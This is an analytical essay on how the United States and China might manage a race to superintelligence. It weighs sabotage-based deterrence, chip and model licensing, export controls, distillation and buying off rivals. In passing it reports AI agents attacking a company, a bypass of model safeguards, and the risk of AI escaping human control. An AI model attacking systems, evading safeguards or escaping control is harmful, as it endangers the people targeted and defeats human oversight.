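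Mazarr quotes a warning from the earlier RAND critique that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides would watch each other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Inspections and regular talks would make misjudgements less likely.

This reply is right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the danger, because a frightened government might attack on poor intelligence whether or not it had a theory of deterrence. But the reply does not show that MAIM would work. Unless inspectors could reliably detect a recursion, governments would be relying on spies, whose reports might be wrong in the way Arnold fears. Reliable inspection would also remove many of the obstacles to a treaty.

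Sabotage could also come too late. Barnett and Scher say that states must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time the rival needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Suppose that agencies need six weeks to confirm a recursion, leaders take two weeks to decide, and the sabotage takes four weeks. Those twelve weeks would be fast enough if a recursion needed a year to produce superintelligence, but too slow if it needed a month.

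David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if those projections prove too optimistic. Nobody has observed a recursion, so the projections are weak evidence. The suggestion of an earlier red line is more persuasive, but it would prohibit more ordinary research and so be harder for either country to accept.

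### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney point out that sabotage, like an airstrike, might only delay a rival's project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its AI project, because it would lose the project whether it gave in or was sabotaged.

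Suppose a rival values superintelligence at 100 and would spend 10 on the project. If sabotage would stop the project with probability *p*, the rival's expected gain from going ahead is 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10, so it is deterred only if *p* is above 90%. If other states could also inflict a loss of 100 whenever they stopped the project, *p* would only have to be above 45%. Nuclear deterrence can work despite much more uncertainty because the punishment is so severe.

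Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. The state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid an attack. In the example, raising the cost of the project from 10 to 30 lowers the required probability of successful sabotage from 90% to 70%, though some of that money would buy defences that make sabotage less likely to succeed.

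This reply supports the claim that threatening sabotage can make a dangerous project slower and more expensive, but not the original claim that it would persuade a rival never to start. Slowing the project is still useful, especially if governments use the time to negotiate.

Each successive attack might also cause less delay. Barnett and Scher ask whether states could sabotage a project repeatedly, since its defenders would learn from each attack. If the first attack caused a three-month delay and each later one caused half as much as the one before, the total delay would never exceed six months. China trails the United States by more than that, about eight months.

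Barnett and Scher also say that the main projects would need enough security to stop terrorists from stealing their models, but not enough to keep out a rival state's intelligence services. It is hard to see how a company could achieve this, because measures that stop criminals usually make spying more difficult too, and a weakness left open for Chinese spies might also let others in.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. That would make the balance dangerously unstable, because a government would no longer have a mild way to object. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardened its project and refused inspections, even after milder attacks, would at least have confirmed its "belligerent intentions" to other states.

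This is their weakest reply, because a government may harden its data centres out of fear of sabotage, and MAIM would give it good reason for that fear. If China followed Burdette and Demelash's advice to disperse and harden data centres, and the United States treated this as proof of aggression, a defensive measure could start the conflict it was meant to avoid.

A rival might prefer theft to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal the weights of an American model, which would let it stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. The defender of MAIM who commented on their article counted theft as a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft would not prevent an AI from escaping human control, and two governments would then be running the same model.

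### The will to carry out the threat

The threat would deter China only if China believed that the United States might sabotage its project and was ready for the consequences, and the same is true in reverse. Wildeford and Delaney think the attacks might be deterred too. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which, as they read it, allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

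Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that vague red lines can work. But if that threat works, it protects American data centres and so makes a Chinese threat of sabotage less believable. For MAIM to work, the United States would have to exempt limited attacks on its AI projects from its nuclear deterrent, or at least let China think it would.

Wildeford and Delaney also note that governments regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. For MAIM to work, leaders would have to start regarding some training runs as acts of war and be very confident that superintelligence would be decisive. Perhaps neither government is that confident. Abecassis also doubts that states would have this much foresight.

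Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and need little encouragement to do so. They expect attitudes to change as officials learn more about superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. RAND's 2025 exercises give them some support, since many players wanted to sabotage a Chinese system they knew little about.

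Their answer is convincing for the lower end of the ladder. Governments spy on one another constantly, and both the United States and Israel have secretly sabotaged weapons programmes. The answer is much less convincing for a large, open cyberattack or an airstrike on a nuclear-armed state.

MAIM's critics and defenders also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called MAIM "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, because it is the state seeking total dominance that is coercing others. Many people might accept this as a moral argument if a recursion were under way, but it would probably fail as a legal argument because a training run is not an armed attack.

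Secrecy also makes sabotage harder to use as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state could use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it had gone too far. But a covert attack works by looking like an ordinary technical failure, and engineers who think they have a software fault will fix it and carry on. To send a warning, a state would have to let the rival recognise the sabotage, and would then be more exposed to retaliation.

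If the rival did recognise the sabotage, it might still blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate the methods of another state's hackers. A Russian attack that appeared to come from China could lead the United States to retaliate against China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. During such a crisis, a sudden failure at a large American data centre might look like the start of a Chinese attack.

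### What a state would get for complying

A rival that abandoned its recursion would want assurance that the leader would abandon its own and that nobody would sabotage the rival's permitted research. MAIM would partly provide this, because both sides would remain vulnerable and each could respond if the other cheated. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would prefer MAIM to a race that both treat as a national emergency, and they expect it to lead to real agreements. Few governments would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations.

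The same network access can be used for monitoring and for attack. A Chinese agency that had entered an American laboratory's network to check on its progress could also damage the project. If American engineers found the intruders, they would have to close the gap in their defences, and China might then sabotage the project before it lost its remaining access. Official inspections would give both sides information with less of this danger, but governments would have to agree to them first.

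A compliant state would also want more than safety from attack, because it would be giving up the economic gains from more advanced AI and threats alone would not compensate it. Barnett and Scher therefore ask whether credible promises of non-aggression, or some sharing of the benefits, could help states move from threats to an agreement.

### From mutual sabotage to an "Off Switch"

Barnett and Scher treat a world like the one MAIM describes as one of four possible futures and call it "Threat of Sabotage". They are very unsure whether it is likely or would be stable. They rate its risk of war as high, the risk that people lose control of AI as middling, and the risk of misuse by terrorists and others as low. They prefer an "Off Switch", which means building the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and then halting it. They rate all three risks as low in that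 case, though they admit that it would be difficult to bring about. MIRI has campaigned for such a halt, so these ratings are best read as a statement of its position.

Their analysis of what would make mutual sabotage more stable is useful whatever one thinks of a halt. States could make it easier to see what others are doing, as the Open Skies Treaty did for armed forces by allowing reconnaissance flights over members' territory. States could also lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required members to scrap warships.

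If AI that can automate research already existed, fewer chips might not be enough. Governments might have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that deletion would be hard to verify, since a hidden copy would restore the capability at once. They also propose an early agreement against secret projects, which might ban data centres in bunkers or submarines. They suggest tracking the location of all AI chips before anyone has a reason to hide them.

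Some questions on their list show how far MAIM is from a working policy. One is what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. Another is how a state could show that its retaliation would target only data centres, not cities. A government that attacked before settling this would be relying on its enemy to guess that cities were not targets.

With enough monitoring and smaller data centres, a system of mutual sabotage would closely resemble the Off Switch. It would differ mainly in how it began, because governments would accept inspections for fear of attack and would not first have to agree that superintelligence was too dangerous to build. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise see deterrence as a path to cooperation. But Barnett and Scher point out a gap in a system based only on fear of a rival's dominance. If the United States and China somehow convinced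 each other that neither would seek dominance, both might still rush to build superintelligence for the money and lose control of it.

### Resilience and restraint

Two proposals from RAND reject both sabotage and limits on AI development. Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy starts from the danger that states will race to AGI because they expect whoever gets there first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It draws on the changes that made the Cold War's nuclear rivalry more stable. If the American AI industry could survive an attack and American forces could quickly counter new AI-enabled weapons, an enemy would have less to gain from attacking before or after it built AGI.

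They propose this to avoid disaster whichever country comes first and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible, not to win the race. A state could begin this work alone, which is a considerable advantage over any plan that requires Chinese consent.

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds promises and reassurance. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience, which means that the United States would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks and other emergencies.

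The plan depends on Mazarr's expectation, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, with large gains in some fields and slow progress in others. Like Fearon, he thinks testing and manufacturing would delay many of the benefits. No single moment would then give one country complete dominance, so neither side would need to attack. He sees a greater danger in a growing number of separate incidents, such as an attempt to make a deadly pathogen or an AI that causes harm on its own, which sabotaging China's data centres would do little to prevent.

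He also observes that neither government appears to expect a sudden strategic defeat. American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition. He accepts that this could change if one clear threshold appeared. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would be such a threshold, and this is their main disagreement with him.

MAIM would risk war to prevent something that was not going to happen, if Mazarr is right. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, resilience could protect the project that was about to overtake everyone else. They warn that a secretive and heavily hardened race would cause panic. A promise not to attack would also be hardest to keep when a government thought its rival was about to gain control over it.

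The same preparations can also serve opposite purposes. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would refuse to accept MAIM, protect and conceal its projects, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. That would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory. Much of the construction would be identical to what Mazarr recommends to promote stability. China would see the United States concealing and fortifying its data centres and would have to guess which strategy this served.

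Some forms of resilience avoid this problem. Better protection for hospitals and power grids, spare capacity for essential services and more secure nuclear forces would reduce the damage that a rival's AI could do, without hiding how far the leader's project had got. They would also help against attacks by terrorists or by an AI that nobody controlled.

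## Licensing a rival's AI

A leading state could let a rival's AI project continue under conditions. An international body or a group of states could decide who may develop the most advanced AI. The leader could also license the chips the rival needs. Or it could build AGI first and license the rival to use it, while keeping the model weights to itself. The United States tried versions of the last two in 2026, so there is some evidence of how they work.

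### Licensing the development of advanced AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Its members would agree on minimum safety standards. Each government would write these into its own law and appoint a regulator, which might license AI companies and data centres, test models or cap the compute used to train them. The organisation would then check whether each country's rules met the standards and whether its regulator enforced them.

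A country that failed would lose its certificate. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with its AI, and could stop selling it specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring every member to write these trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Sanctions usually fail because many governments have to agree to impose them. Under this rule, the bans would take effect unless governments agreed not to impose them. The "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran worked similarly.

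The plan borrows from the bodies that govern civil aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The task force lists countries with weak controls, and banks become wary of dealing with them. Pakistan spent four years on its "grey list" and tightened its laws to get off it in 2022. But the task force decides by consensus, and although it suspended Russia's membership in 2023, its members rejected Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. If an AI organisation also needed consensus, including China's consent, China could block its own decertification.

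A group of states could start the organisation without China. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say that a few major players could set it up and use their trade rules to draw others in. This might work on a small country, but China is the world's largest exporter of goods. As its factories adopt AI, a ban on products made with Chinese AI would come close to a ban on Chinese products, which few importers could do without.

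The certification plan protects secrets better than most because national regulators would deal with the laboratories, and no international inspector would need to see an American company's code. But the leading state would have to rely on Chinese officials to report violations by China's most valuable companies. Trager and colleagues also leave out AI built under a state's direct authority for its military or intelligence services. They argued in 2023 that private companies led the field and that military arms control would take longer. But a government racing to AGI could remove a laboratory from the system by taking it over. Certification might therefore make commercial AI safer without covering the project that the leading state fears most.

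*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, proposes licensing frontier AI systems themselves and compares them to medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and, separately, safe to deploy. They would also have to report all security incidents and carry liability insurance. The check before training matters most in a race between states, because a developer that lost its licence afterwards would still have the weights.

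Bengio also told the Council that AI companies have "no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit to. If he is right, no developer could honestly pass his test today, so the licence would amount to a ban until safety research caught up. Insurance could have a similar effect. In 1957 the US Congress capped the liability of nuclear plant operators because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and insurers may be just as reluctant to cover AI. Bengio did not say who would issue the licences. The United States, which rejects any global regulator, would presumably insist on licensing its own companies.

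President Macron of France has proposed making market access depend on the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. He brought governments and companies together behind the call on 9 November 2026. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers who sign it agree to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Independent assessments would cover malicious use and loss of control, and the non-sensitive results would go in a public directory. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, but Macron's later proposal would make loss of market access the penalty.

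To make this a real licence, a government would have to turn the principles into law, choose the assessors and decide what counts as failure. The European Union has gone furthest. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and, if necessary, order the model off the market.

The threat of exclusion should work well on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Paris Call and want European customers. It would work less well on Chinese laboratories that publish their models' weights, since anyone can download the models without buying anything from the laboratories. A government that built AGI for its own use would not need foreign customers.

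### Licensing the chips

Since January 2026 the US Commerce Department has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to Chinese buyers. The seller must have the chips tested in the United States, show that American customers will still have enough chips, and check that the buyer will not pass them to the armed forces. Sales to China cannot exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and the government collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States. A company that breaks the conditions risks fines, prosecution and the loss of future licences.

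Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, still the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, as Chinese companies tried to develop their own, The Straits Times reports. He thought those companies were probably many years behind. Bessent had an interest in presenting American policy as a success, and orders could be low because companies dislike the terms or because their government has told them not to buy.

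Either explanation would make sense after what happened to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy earlier export rules. In April 2025 the United States halted sales to China by requiring a licence. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August it demanded 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators had meanwhile summoned Nvidia to ask whether anyone could track the chips or disable them remotely, which Nvidia denied. Beijing then discouraged companies from buying them.

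Supporters of chip sales argue that selling to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on American technology, while opponents say that every chip adds to China's compute. Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, which weakens the supporters' case, because licensing sales cannot make developers dependent on chips they choose not to buy.

Chinese companies could also rent computing time on advanced chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as American controls on China tightened. Data centres there could serve Chinese customers while the chips stayed outside China.

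On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At the training speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would take almost three years to match GPT-5's training compute. Suppliers without a licence can therefore still rent a Chinese company enough computing power for experiments and small services, but not enough to train a leading model quickly.

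The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. It could hardly train one large model that way, but it could run its existing models for many customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers customers from other countries that use the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies. The rule exempts systems used only for commercial recommendations, such as those that choose videos on social media.

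Private companies have to do most of the checking. A chip supplier must ask a data centre who owns its customers. If the data centre will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators already renting to Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict its imports or blacklist companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that files monthly reports.

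The rule may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that the department had supported a bill to give it the authority to control such services. Anyone who challenged the rule in court could cite both facts. The department also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

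Officials now claim that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although many companies had thought it was legal. This may help prosecutors, but it makes American licences less attractive, because a Chinese laboratory cannot safely plan years of research around permission that a later official might reinterpret.

China can license inputs too. It dominates the supply of rare earths and minerals such as gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. The two countries' trade truce was due for renewal by 10 January 2027, and China had only suspended its ban on exporting several minerals to the United States. Each government therefore has a reason not to cut the other off, but also a reason to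 find new suppliers before the other does.

### Licensing the use of a finished AGI

A state that already had AGI could run it in its own data centres and let Chinese companies, hospitals and ministries use it over a network. The provider would check its customers' identities, refuse prohibited requests, such as those for help with weapons or AI research, and watch for abuse. It could suspend access for one customer or the whole country within minutes.

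Licensing would give the rival many of the economic benefits of AGI without the cost, delay and danger of building it. If Kyle Chan is right that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI for factories and public services, access might give them much of what they want. The leader would earn money, keep the weights and see how people used its system. Licensing would also remove one of the rival's reasons to keep building, the fear of falling behind economically.

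A government can withdraw this kind of access quickly, as an order to Anthropic showed in June 2026. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the US government had told it to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to fewer customers with some safeguards removed. Officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for finding software flaws. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

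The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, unless the Commerce Department gave them a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to separate its customers by nationality. It said the problem was narrow and that the government had not sent it detailed written support for the order.

America's allies reacted within days, at a G7 summit in France. Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", as KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports. He said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress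 on broadening access*.

The G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Distrust had begun before the order. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026) notes that the European Commission had already announced measures on technological sovereignty that month. France is an American ally and does not fear an American attack, yet the order strengthened its wish for its own AI. China has much more to fear from dependence and would not qualify as a trusted partner.

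A provider can also fail a customer without cutting off its access. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, it defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Safeguards meant to stop hackers had hindered a company defending itself from an attack. A Chinese government that relied on a licensed American AGI would have to worry that the AGI would refuse to help in an emergency, especially a conflict with the United States.

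Chinese factories and ministries would be sending their designs and plans to computers under American jurisdiction, where the provider could normally read them. Some chips can keep data encrypted while processing it, so that the data centre's operator cannot read it. But this would make it much harder for the leading state to see whether its rival was using the AGI to design weapons or build its own AGI.

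The rival could also train a copy on the system's answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with its models, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the evidence was substantial. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check the account records. But distillation is a standard technique, and Chinese laboratories have an obvious motive to use it.

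Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could look like ordinary use. A national licence would make detection much harder. If ten million people in China each sent an AGI 20 requests a day, 16 million exchanges would make up less than two hours of traffic. The provider could limit each customer's use and hide the model's reasoning, but each limit would make the licence less valuable to honest users.

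A distilled copy would be worse than the original in some ways, since it learns only from the answers its makers collect, but it would narrow the gap, and the rival could keep it after losing access to the original. A leader worried about this might keep its best system for itself and license a weaker one. The rival would then stay behind as long as it relied on the licence, and would have another reason to build its own system.

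The November rule also removed the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exporting model weights, which the government never enforced. For now, foreigners' access to the best American models depends mostly on the companies' own policies and on sudden orders like the one in June.

### What happens if the leader withdraws the licence

A leading state can use a licence to control its rival only if it can withdraw the licence. But the easier the licence is to withdraw, the riskier it is for the rival to rely on it. The damage from withdrawal would depend on what the rival had left.

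| What the leader withdraws | What the rival still has | How soon it suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Certification or access to markets | Its laboratories, chips and models | Over months, as it loses sales and supplies |
| Licences to buy chips | The chips already delivered | Over years, as they become outdated |
| Rented computing | Its models and data, if it has copies elsewhere | At once, unless it can move the work |
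| Access to the leader's AGI | Whatever it has learned or copied from the answers | At once |

A chip licence would be safer for a rival to accept than access to a finished AGI, because the chips would keep working if the leader later withdrew the licence. That would also give the leader less control. The leader could regain control by selling chips that it could disable remotely, but Chinese regulators' questions to Nvidia in 2025 suggest that Beijing would refuse to buy them.

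Suppose that using a licensed AGI for ten years would be worth 100 to the rival, but that a sudden cut-off would disrupt its economy so badly that the arrangement ended up worth nothing. Keeping its own project in reserve would use up 10 of that value, but would lower the loss from a cut-off from 100 to 20. The reserve project is worthwhile if the rival thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 12.5%. After June 2026, even an ally might think the chance is higher than that.

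The rival's reserve project is what the leader wanted to prevent. The leader could require the rival to close the project in exchange for the licence, but it would then need inspectors to look for hidden laboratories and chips, as under a treaty ban. It would also be asking the rival to give up its only protection against being cut off from the leader's AI.

The leader could promise to give notice before withdrawing access. But if the rival needed eight months to finish its own AGI, a year's notice would weaken the threat of withdrawal, because the rival could replace the licensed system before losing it. A month's notice would preserve the threat but do little to reassure the rival.

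A licence that the leader could never revoke would solve the rival's problem. The surest way to provide one would be to hand over the model's weights and enough chips to run them. The rival could then copy the system, remove its safeguards and train it further, and the leader would have no more control than if the rival had built AGI itself.

### When a rival might accept

Most countries have no realistic chance of building AGI soon, so they would give up little by accepting a licence. A rival a few months behind would give up much more. It might still accept if it could do comparable harm to the leader in return, for example by withholding rare earths, or if it could buy access from competing providers in several countries. It might also accept if it thought its own AGI would be dangerous, but it would then have to trust the leader's engineers more than its own.

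China is most likely to accept a licence as a stopgap. It could buy chips and use American models where they were useful while it kept developing its own. The United States could therefore infer little from China's acceptance about whether China had given up.

China's public statements suggest it would be more open to an international system than to one run from Washington. In 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused unnamed developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" and putting up technological barriers, according to CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023). He wanted international rules flexible enough for each country to make its own regulations. His successor, Fu Cong, told the Council in September 2026 that the world should attach equal importance to development and security.

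The certification plan partly fits this position, because Chinese regulators would license Chinese companies. But it would also let a small group start the scheme and deny chips to everyone outside, both practices that Zhang condemned. China would probably want to help write the standards from the beginning and get better access to chips in return for meeting them. To provide that access, the United States would have to relax the controls it tightened in November.

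## Buying a rival off

A licence lets the rival keep using AI on the leader's conditions. The leader could instead offer it money, technology, security guarantees or a share of control over the finished system in return for not building AGI. The rival would have to end its largest training runs and admit inspectors. Both could gain, because the leader would no longer have to hurry and the rival would get something out of a race it would probably have lost.

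### What the leader could offer

Benefit-sharing means giving another state goods, money or services that advanced AI produces. Power-sharing means giving it influence or control over the AI system itself. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could trade the gains from AI for cooperation, counts an offer as power-sharing if it makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. New medicines and supervised use of an American model would be benefits, while unsupervised use of the best model, or a vote on what it may do, would be power.

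Some offers are hard to classify. A grant that the leader can cancel next year is a benefit, but a huge payment it cannot take back could change the balance of power, because the recipient could spend the money on weapons or chips. To limit a benefit's effect, the essay suggests offering models one to three generations behind the best, systems that do a single job such as designing drugs, or access at reduced speed. Security offers range from defences against biological weapons to a promise of military protection, though China would probably not want American protection.

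The essay cites the Marshall Plan as its precedent. This American aid helped western Europe recover after the Second World War and strengthened its alliance with the United States. The plan worked with friendly countries, but when the United States invited the Soviet Union to take part in 1947, Stalin refused because he suspected the aid would give the Americans influence over his economy. He also kept eastern Europe out.

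Benefits might persuade countries with little to give up, but according to the essay, they probably would not persuade a major rival to close its AGI project. That seems right for China, because no benefit would replace the protection a Chinese AGI would offer against an American one.

### What the rival would accept

Suppose the rival has a 0.2 chance of winning the race, and winning is worth 80 more to it than coming second. Racing is then worth 16 to it (0.2 × 80), so it would turn down an offer of 10 even if it were certain that the leader would keep its word. An offer of 30 is worth almost twice as much as racing, but if the leader broke its promise, the rival would be no better off than if it had lost the race. The rival should therefore accept only if it thinks the chance of the leader keeping its word is above 0.53 (16 ÷ 30).

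The leader will also pay only so much. If it too values victory at 80, removing the rival raises its chance of winning from 0.8 to 1, which is worth 16. That matches the rival's price but leaves nothing to compensate the rival for the risk of not being paid. The leader would pay 30 only if ending the race were worth at least another 14 to it, perhaps because its engineers could take more time over safety. If ending the race were worth another 20, the leader could offer up to 36, and the rival would accept that if it thought the chance of being paid was above 0.44.

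A rival that fears the race will accept a worse offer. If it expected to lose 6 from accidents during the race, it would value racing at only 10 and would accept a promise of 30 if the chance of being paid were above one in three. In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy wants President Trump to agree with China that nobody will build superintelligence. His "stick" is a threat of cyberattacks on data centres, and his only "carrot" is China's own worry about AI, with no payment. His evidence for that worry is warnings from Chinese academics and a Communist Party document that lists AI among other risks, which is thin support for a deal of this size.

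The rival could also try to buy off the leader, but racing is worth 64 to the leader in this example, four times what it is worth to the rival. Few states that are behind could offer that much.

### The entente plan and its critics

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the best-known plan for buying off rivals in October 2024. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking tools away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the benefits than continuing to compete. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian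 nuclear technology. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The coalition would make China an offer only after becoming much stronger. By then China would have little chance of winning, so it would accept a small offer, but it would also have little power to make the coalition keep its promise. And if Chinese leaders learned of the plan early, they would have a reason to race before the coalition became that strong.

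*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* points out that, besides requiring an end to AGI development, the plan would also have the coalition use the same AI to defeat censorship in autocracies, which would help to democratise them. The leaders of the Communist Party would decide whether China accepts, and accepting would threaten their own rule. They could therefore reject an offer that made most Chinese citizens better off.

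The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the plan within days in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that if the West pursues an entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects someone to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, so neither side would win. He wants countries to develop "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable systems that do particular jobs. Each government would set safety standards for its own sake, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could not release AGI, or in the riskiest cases even develop it, until they could prove quantitatively that it was safe. The United States and China would then share an interest in making other countries adopt similar rules.

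Tegmark and Amodei both think people could lose control of AGI, but Amodei expects developers to keep control. One reader of Tegmark's article replied that the choice depends on whether losing control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Tegmark's alternative would cost much less than buying off a rival, but it works only if both governments decide AGI is not worth the risk.

A later article in Current Affairs criticised Amodei for reducing international relations to good democracies against bad autocracies. He seems to have moved further from making China an offer. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his June 2026 essay described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that use supply chains and export controls to cut themselves off from autocracies. His company, Anthropic, follows a similar policy. Chhabra (2025),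 speaking for the company, told a Senate committee that it denies access to its models in China and to majority Chinese-owned firms elsewhere. With the American chip controls of November 2026, China now faces most of the entente's pressure and has received little of what the plan would offer in return.

### Selling the rival a stake

Foreigners could share in AGI by owning part of the company that builds it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more AGI companies sell shares to investors all over the world, including rival governments. Each country might be able to buy up to 20%. The American government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks this promise would be firmer than one in a new treaty, because it would rest on familiar property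 law and because powerful Americans would own shares too and would lose money if the government seized the company.

He also argues that foreign ownership would be fairer than a national project. If the United States nationalised AGI, about 96% of the world's people would have no stake in it.

Shares can give their owners a profit without much power. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes each, and suggests selling the last two classes only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Suppose a company had 900 one-vote shares, 90 ten-vote shares and ten 1,000-vote shares. If China's government owned 200 of the one-vote shares, it would receive 20% of the profits but cast only 1.7% of the votes.

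Bostrom concedes that such a stake would not make America's rivals abandon their own projects today. The United States could still refuse to sell them its most advanced AI, so they would worry about depending on it. He thinks shares might make the race less urgent, and that rivals might even step back altogether if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was likely to end in catastrophe. He has said he put the model forward for comparison with others, not out of strong conviction.

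Property rights are least secure during a conflict, when a rival would need their protection. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They were responding to a war, but China would expect the same treatment in a conflict over Taiwan. American officials can also block foreign investments or limit the investors' votes on security grounds, and a fifth of an AGI company is the kind of purchase they would block.

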